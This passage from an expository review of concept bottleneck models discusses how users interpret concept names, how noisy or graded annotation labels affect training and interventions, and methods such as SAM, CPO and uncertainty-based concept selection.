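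Seven of the 12 made 93 changes in total, affecting at most 4% of the concept values. The changes generally maintained or improved agreement with the SkinCon labels, so these doctors seem to have read the names much as the dataset's annotators did. But the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than people would, which would be a problem even if everyone agreed on what the names mean.

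Neither study isolates how users read concept names. In both, people saw the model's answer before giving their own, so a value they left unchanged may mean they agreed, weren't sure or didn't bother to look. A better test would hide the model's answers and require a judgement on every concept. Half the participants would see only the names, and the other half would also see the definitions used for the labels. If the second group matched the labels much more often, the names alone would be misleading people.

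### Names that nobody has defined

Many newer models use no human concept labels. Developers ask a language model for phrases that describe each class, such as "a long, curved bill". An image–text model, trained on a large collection of pictures and captions, then scores how well each phrase fits each picture. It converts the phrase and the picture into two lists of numbers, and the score is higher the more closely the lists match.

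No annotation protocol defines how curved the bill has to be. The score depends on how people wrote captions, and a phrase can match a picture well because the two often occur in similar contexts. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model wrongly classified a picture as a barbershop. The concept "a sign that says barbershop" had a high score, although no such sign was visible. Other things in the picture that tend to go with barbershops may have raised the score.

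Here there is a correct label even without a protocol, because anyone can check whether the sign is there. A phrase like "a slender build" is harder because it has no sharp boundary in ordinary language, no annotator has labelled the pictures with it, and a user cannot find out where the model's scores would separate slender from not slender.

The usual tests of these models don't involve users either. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, rose from 81.7% to 87.1% when a program automatically raised the scores of concepts labelled as present. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model classifies a picture from a written caption, and in the "human intervention" a program adds the top-ranked concept for the correct class to that caption. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most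 often got wrong. The result shows that the added phrase affects the prediction, but the program knew the correct class when it chose the phrase, so the test doesn't show whether a person looking at the picture would choose it.

Developers could check a concept name by showing people the pictures that score highest for it and asking what the pictures have in common. A study of 72 people in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) included a similar task, with answers of one or two words. If people answered "long legs" or "herons" for the pictures that score highest for "a slender build", the phrase would be a poor name for whatever the score measures.

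### When rough agreement is enough

*The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) provides good evidence that people use words slightly differently all the time and still understand one another. One player named each of 30 colour samples, and another player saw only the name and tried to pick the right sample. The study compared 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers with a simulation based on the names that people used. The simulated receiver chose at random among the samples it had given that name itself, or among all 30 if it had never used the name.

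Real receivers did better than the simulation. For example, English speakers used 19 different terms for a group of teal samples, and receivers still chose appropriate samples. When the English-speaking pairs played again, knowing that someone would have to find the colour from the name, they got about 16% more samples exactly right.

This supports the reply, but the game was easier than reading a concept name because the receiver could see all the samples and only had to find the best match. Two people who disagree about where grey ends could still agree on which of 30 samples is the greyest. A user who sees "grey wing: present" has nothing to compare the wing with and must decide whether it is grey enough. Developers could make the task more like the game by showing grey, brown and buff together and asking which fits best. People in conversation can also ask each other what they meant,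 which users can't do with a label on a screen.

For most concepts, a small difference in meaning matters little to a user who only wants a general idea of why a model chose "Gray Catbird". It matters more to a user who changes a concept value, especially if the concept has very different weights for the likely classes. In the earlier catbird example, "grey wing" has a weight of 2 for both the catbird and the mockingbird, so a disagreement about it can't affect the choice between them. "Black crown" has weights of 3 and −2, so changing it from 0 to 1 shifts the comparison by 5 points. The prediction could easily depend on whether the user counts very dark brown as black.

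Small differences in how people read a concept name also matter when they count cases. Suppose a company uses a model to report how many of its emails put "time pressure" on customers. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of emails, but a slightly stricter or looser reading of the phrase would consistently push the total in one direction. And if people assume that others share their reading, as Marti and colleagues found for similarity judgements, neither the company nor the report's readers are likely to ask which reading the model learned. Developers would do better to show the definition next to the name by default, starting with the concepts that most influence the result.

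## Whether models should learn corrected labels or graded ones

When people disagree about a wing, for whatever reason, a developer still has to enter a value for it before training a model. The developer can work out whether 0 or 1 is right and make the model robust to the remaining mistakes, or record a number in between. The argument for correcting labels relies largely on experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt a dataset's labels.

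### What random mistakes do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, started from the 112 class-level labels in CUB and flipped each one with a fixed probability, independently of all the others. They did the same to AwA2, a set of 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They then trained concept bottleneck models on the damaged labels:

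| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, CUB | Class accuracy, CUB | Concept accuracy, AwA2 | Class accuracy, AwA2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

When 40% of the CUB labels are flipped, concept accuracy falls by only 11 points, but the model can hardly identify any birds. Concept accuracy is a poor measure of the damage because even a model that always predicts "absent" scores well. The damage is smaller on AwA2, probably because it has roughly 750 pictures of each animal, compared with about 60 of each bird species in CUB, so random mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

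Flipping the species labels instead did little harm. Park and colleagues explain that the model predicts species with a single linear layer, which is too simple to memorise wrong labels.

The noise damaged some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible.

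Users couldn't fully repair this damage afterwards. When a program replaced every predicted concept with its original label, the model trained on undamaged labels identified 99.8% of the birds. Models trained with 10%, 20% and 30% noise identified 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4%. The model trained with 40% noise identified only 53.1%, which is lower than the undamaged model's accuracy without corrections.

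This happens because an intervention changes the concept values but not the weights that turn them into a species. At 40% noise, "grey back" had lost most of its influence on the prediction of Le Conte's sparrow, although it had been one of the most useful concepts for that species, so a user who correctly enters "grey back" barely changes the result. Models trained on noisy labels were also less tolerant of wrong corrections. These findings are a good reason to fix serious labelling problems before training instead of relying on users to correct the resulting errors.

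### Flatter solutions and better questions

Park and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), changes how the model learns. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that give a low loss on the training data. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change ε, of size at most ρ:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(*w* + ε) ]

At each step, the program moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Park and colleagues analyzed a simplified model and found that this works like a penalty on large weights and activations, which limits the influence of wrong labels.

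The second remedy changes which concepts the user corrects first. It ranks them by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the predicted probability *p* is 0.5:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Here is the class accuracy on CUB with and without ten simulated corrections:

| Training and corrections | No added noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
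| Ordinary, no corrections | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary, ten random concepts | 76.8% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary, ten most uncertain concepts | 87.0% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| SAM, no corrections | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| SAM, ten most uncertain concepts | 90.9% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the right concepts to correct. At 20% noise, ten well-chosen corrections raise the model's accuracy above that of an uncorrected model trained without added noise, but at 40% neither SAM nor the corrections help much. SAM's own gain is largest when there is no added noise, so it may be a better way to train this model in general, or the original labels may already have contained many mistakes that it helps with.

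Asking about the most uncertain concepts works well in this experiment because the simulated user always has an answer. A score near 0.5 may mean that the network can't reliably detect something a person can see easily, or that the wing is halfway between grey and brown. In the second case, the program has picked the question the user is least able to answer.

### Preferring a label without trusting it

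Even perfect annotators wouldn't prevent every labelling mistake. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that developers usually crop pictures at random during training. If the crop removes a bird's tail, the picture is still labelled "black tail".

Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), assumes only that the recorded labels are better than the model's own guesses. Its loss is:

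L = −E[ log σ( log(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log(π(c′|x) / π₀(c′|x)) ) ]

Here c is the set of recorded labels for image x, and c′ is a set sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. π(c|x) is the probability the model gives to c, and π₀ is a prior distribution, which cancels out if it is uniform. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and E is the average over images and random draws.

For a single concept, let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If the random draw matches the label, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from it. If the draw differs, the loss reduces to −log *p*, which is ordinary cross-entropy, the standard loss for this task. The draw differs with probability 1 − *p*, so the average strength of the label's influence on the model's score is:

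- 1 − *p* with cross-entropy
- (1 − *p*)² with CPO

Once the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9, the label's influence falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so training does little to make the model more confident. But when the probability is 0.1, the influence falls only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.81. CPO therefore seems to protect the model mainly from becoming too sure of a wrong label, and does less to stop it from learning the label in the first place.

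Penaloza and colleagues report that mislabelled concepts reduce performance by 25% in some cases, and that CPO consistently outperformed cross-entropy on three real-world datasets, with and without added noise.

When the only options are "present" and "absent", preferring one still means deciding whether a vague concept applies, even though "grey" can describe a pewee's wing better than "white" does without being exactly right. CPO can also distort the extent of disagreement. If workers mark 80% of a group of nearly identical wings "grey", cross-entropy is lowest when the model's score is 0.8. By the influence formula above, CPO would settle at the score *s* where 0.8(1 − *s*)² = 0.2*s*², which is about 0.67. This might not affect the predicted species, but it would mislead a user who took the score to be the share of people who would call the wing grey.

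### How clean the clean labels are

Park and colleagues' labels contain noise even before any is added. They are majority votes for each species, and they match what the workers recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Each species has its own list of values, so replacing every concept with these labels effectively gives the model the species. That is how the model trained without added noise reaches 99.8% accuracy, and it doesn't show that an expert who described the photographs accurately would do as well.

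In Saralajew and colleagues' audit, the model's class accuracy fell by 15 points when they trained it on the workers' own labels instead of the class-level ones, whereas Park and colleagues' model lost 24 points when a program flipped a similar share of the labels at random. The models and training methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the smaller loss is what one would expect if many of the workers' labels that differed from the vote accurately described individual birds.

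Random flips also can't show why some concepts are more fragile than others. Park and colleagues write that this vulnerability is "likely rooted in greater semantic ambiguity". However, their program flipped labels equally often whether or not a person would find the concept ambiguous.

Rarity is a simpler explanation, and Park and colleagues mention it themselves. After 40% of labels have flipped, the "present" labels for a rare concept are almost all wrong:

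| Share of photographs where the concept is originally present | Share of "present" labels that are right after 40% flips |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 5% | 7% |

A model that learns from such labels may well answer "absent" too often, which would make it right about most of the concepts a species lacks and wrong about many of those it has. This fits the 98.6% and 39.6% figures fairly well, since ambiguity alone shouldn't make a model do worse than a coin toss. To test for ambiguity, researchers could compare concepts that are equally rare and equally easy to see, and check whether the same number of flips reduces accuracy more for the ones people disagree about.

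Human mistakes are also less random than errors added by a program. If a program randomly flips 20% of the labels for "grey wing" on 24 photographs of one species, most of the labels will almost certainly still be correct, but if most workers make the same mistake, most of the labels will be wrong. Experiments with random flips may therefore overestimate the harm from some human errors and underestimate the harm from others.

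### Training on a number in between

With a graded label *q* and a predicted score *s*, the usual cross-entropy loss for one concept becomes:

−*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*)

This is lowest when *s* equals *q*, so a label of 0.6 trains the model to output 0.6. Ten nearly identical wings, six labelled 1 and four labelled 0, have the same effect on average. A model could in principle learn graded scores from ordinary labels if it had enough similar pictures and nobody replaced the workers' answers with a vote. CUB has too few photographs of each species for this to work reliably, and its class-level labels remove the variation.

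Collins and colleagues ran an early test of how graded labels affect concept-based models. They first built an artificial dataset called UMNIST. Each example contains ten handwritten digits, all zeros or ones, and the task is to count the ones. A setting δ controls the uncertainty. The concept label for a zero is a random number between 0 and δ, and the label for a one is a random number between 1 − δ and 1. They blended each digit with the opposite digit in the same proportion, so a zero labelled 0.3 appears as a mixture of 70% zero and 30% one.

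Collins and colleagues tested ordinary concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models, a variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Models trained only on definite labels benefited much less from corrections when those corrections were uncertain. Training on moderately uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, even when the amount of uncertainty differed between training and testing, but training on very uncertain labels did harm.

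UMNIST is a favourable case for graded labels because the number describes exactly what the picture shows. In CheXpert, a set of chest x-rays, a label can be "uncertain" without indicating how uncertain. Entering a value above 0 for these labels during interventions worked better than entering 0, which also stands for a definite "absent". Changing the value during training made little difference, perhaps because only about 5% of the annotations were uncertain.

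Researchers also have to convert CUB's confidence ratings ("guessing", "probably" and "definitely") into numbers. Collins and colleagues found that the number they chose for "probably" could greatly affect the model's accuracy after interventions. When a worker was unsure between two bill shapes, spreading that uncertainty over every shape, including those the worker had ruled out, made interventions much less useful.

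Averaging the graded labels across a species gave considerably better results than using each worker's own labels. That isn't surprising, because the averages contain information about the species that a single photograph may not show.

### Eighty-nine people and a slider

To get more detailed labels, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people online to relabel some of the CUB test photographs. Each person answered all 28 questions for each of two birds. They selected every option they thought plausible, such as "brown" and "buff", and dragged a bar to show how probable each one was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 graded answers. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong, so the dataset isn't a typical sample of CUB.

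The most common values in CUB-S are 0, 50 and 100. The peaks at 0 and 100 probably come from people rounding their answers to save effort. The peak at 50 is harder to interpret because the bar started there. Some people may have judged an option as likely as not, but others may have left the bar where it was.

People could give each option up to 100, and many gave the options for a single question more than 100 in total, especially for colours. A bird's back can be both brown and white, so both colours may deserve a high value, even though such values make no sense as probabilities of competing options. Some people were probably also overconfident.

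Collins and colleagues measured how well people's stated probabilities matched the correct answers. People tended to rate likely options too high and unlikely ones too low. But the "correct" answers were the original CUB annotations averaged over each species, which Collins and colleagues stress are "not definitive ground truth". Someone who gives "grey wing" a 50 for a pewee whose wing is halfway between grey and brown would look underconfident if the species label was "present".

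The models performed poorly with these answers. Collins and colleagues chose the next concept to correct either at random or by trying each remaining answer and using the one that most increased the probability of the right species. The second rule requires knowing the species and the person's answers in advance. Even with that rule, some people's answers changed a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training on CUB's coarser certainty marks helped but didn't solve the problem.

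This is a fair criticism of models that can handle only confident users. It doesn't show that graded labels are more accurate, because a graded label can be wrong too. Someone who misreads "crown" makes the same mistake whether they set the bar to 80 or click "present".

### Can a model's own uncertainty replace human answers?

Graded labels are expensive to collect, so it would help if a model trained on ordinary labels were least certain about the pictures people disagree about. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight image classifiers on two datasets in which many people had labelled each picture. In CIFAR-10H, 51 people chose among ten classes, such as "cat" and "ship", for each of 10,000 small pictures. In FER+, up to ten people chose an emotion for each of 3,572 faces.

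For single models, the rank correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24–0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41–0.55 on FER+. A value of 1 would mean both measures rank the pictures in the same order, and 0 no relationship. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight models raised the correlations only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57.

Singh and Pakrashi also found that all eight models agreed on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H pictures and 33.5% of the FER+ faces even though the human annotators didn't. These figures are less worrying than they seem because a single accidental vote counts as disagreement. If each of 51 people clicked the wrong class by accident on 1% of pictures, about 40% of clear pictures would have at least one dissenting vote. The correlations are better evidence because they take account of how divided people were. But even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, since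 another ten people might divide differently over the same face.

The models had learned from one label per picture, and the study tested classes rather than concepts. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't use an ordinary model's scores instead of asking several people. They also cast some doubt on Park and colleagues' second remedy, because the concepts a model is least certain about may not be the ones that need a person's attention.

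Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, train a text model with a separate output that directly predicts how much annotators would disagree. The model also has five concept predictors with different settings, and their lowest and highest probabilities form an interval. If the five give 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If all five give 0.5, the interval has no width. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but only the first suggests that the model needs more training data.

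An interval can show whether the uncertainty affects the final prediction. In the earlier catbird example, the mockingbird leads by 1.4 points when "black crown" is 0.2, but the catbird would lead by 1.6 if "black crown" were 0.8. With an interval from 0.2 to 0.8, either species could lead, whereas a model that used only the average would have to choose one.

Mukherjee and colleagues' main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. The separate output correlated with human uncertainty at up to 0.785, compared with 0.356 for the best alternative. Without the separate output, their own model's correlation also fell to 0.356. The best version trained without the annotators' answers reached 0.523.

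However, this test measured human uncertainty as the share of annotators who answered "unknown". About 75% of the labels for the concept "noise" were "unknown", probably because most reviews don't mention it. The model may have learned mostly to recognise when a review doesn't give the information needed, which is more like a hidden leg than a borderline colour. On two other datasets, one of emotions and one of hateful posts, the best correlations with annotators' disagreement were only 0.20 and 0.46.

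Mukherjee and colleagues use the two kinds of uncertainty to decide what to do with each review:

| Five predictors | Expected human disagreement | Recommended action | Accuracy in this group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree | Low | Accept the prediction | 78.8% |
| Disagree | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| Agree | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| Disagree | High | Decline to predict | 65.3% |

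The model was most accurate on the reviews that it would send to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that it is still worthwhile for a person to check those reviews because people may legitimately disagree about them. That makes sense if someone has the authority to settle the disagreement. But the person checking can't tell how noisy a restaurant was if the review doesn't mention noise.

They also report that accuracy on CEBaB rose by 18.7 points when they corrected the five concepts with the highest expected human disagreement, and by 6.4 points when they corrected the five on which the predictors disagreed most. The difference is hard to interpret because CEBaB has only four concepts, so both rules should have corrected all of them.

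### Uncertain labels from language models

When a language model supplies the concepts, there may be no annotators whose disagreement a developer could measure. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) uses the confidence of an object detector instead. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "yellow eyes". The detector then looks for each concept in the picture and gives any match a confidence between 0 and 1. The method keeps a concept if its confidence is above a threshold.

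Li and Huai don't choose the threshold by hand. They set aside 20% of the training pictures and measure three properties of the concepts that each threshold would keep:

- how closely they match the picture, compared with the concepts of other classes
- how well they cover the full list of features for the class
- how much they differ from one another

They then choose the strictest threshold that keeps the average loss on each measure below a chosen limit. If new pictures resemble the ones they set aside, a theorem guarantees that the expected losses on new pictures will also stay below those limits.

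On CUB, Li and Huai's model identified 75.5% of the birds, compared with 74.4% for the better of two earlier methods. On the hardest species, its accuracy was 25%, compared with 20% for that earlier method. This second gain came from an extra step, in which they pasted image patches showing rare concepts into other training pictures. Without that step, their model also scored 20%.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether individual labels are correct, because none of the three measures compares a label with a person's judgement. A set of concepts can be relevant, varied and complete while some of its labels are wrong. The labels also remain 0 or 1. If the threshold is 0.5, matches with confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, so the model gets no information about which was more doubtful. Li and Huai use uncertainty to filter labels, which makes their method closer to correction than to grading.

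### Three photographs with a label of 0.5

A graded label is useful only if the developer knows which of the three meanings described for 0.6 it has. For example, three photographs could all have the label 0.5 for "white wing". In the first, reeds hide the wing. The second shows a very pale grey wing in full view. The third shows a grey wing with white patches, which five of ten annotators count as white.

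Suppose the model is choosing between two species, A and B. If "white wing" is 0, B leads by 2 points, and if it is 1, A leads by 3. At 0.5, A leads by half a point, so the model predicts A for all three photographs. The best response is different in each case:

| Why the label is 0.5 | What the developer should do with the label | What the user should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wing is out of view | Mark it "can't see" and leave it out of the concept loss | Find another photograph, or treat both species as possible |
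| The colour is borderline | Keep 0.5 as the training label | Leave the value alone and check a concept that separates the species more clearly |
| The annotators read the name differently | Define the name, or replace it with "some white on wing" and "wing mostly white" | Read the definition, then enter 0 or 1 |

In the first photograph, the wing is either white or not, so the true comparison is a 3-point lead for A or a 2-point lead for B. A label of 0.5 gives A a half-point lead, which matches neither. Even as a probability, 0.5 is right only if nothing else in the picture suggests whether the wing is white. A model trained on this label may also learn to associate reeds with half-white wings.

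A value of 0.5 is a reasonable description of the pale grey wing, and neither another photograph nor a more confident user will help. However, the half-point lead is too small to settle the species. The part of the model that predicts the species should also be trained on graded values, because otherwise its output for 0.5 is only interpolated from what it learned for 0 and 1.

In the third photograph, 0.5 doesn't match any annotator's opinion, because five would say the wing is plainly white under their reading and five would say it plainly isn't. With two clearly named concepts, all ten could agree that the wing has some white but isn't mostly white. The user can then give definite answers that have the same meaning in the model.

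An annotation form with a "can't see" option and a way to mark in-between colours would help tell these cases apart. CUB-S keeps each person's answers, but its slider can't distinguish a hidden back from one halfway between brown and grey. Some answers are also mistakes. If nine people say a crow's wing isn't white and the tenth says it is, the label should be 0, not 0.1.
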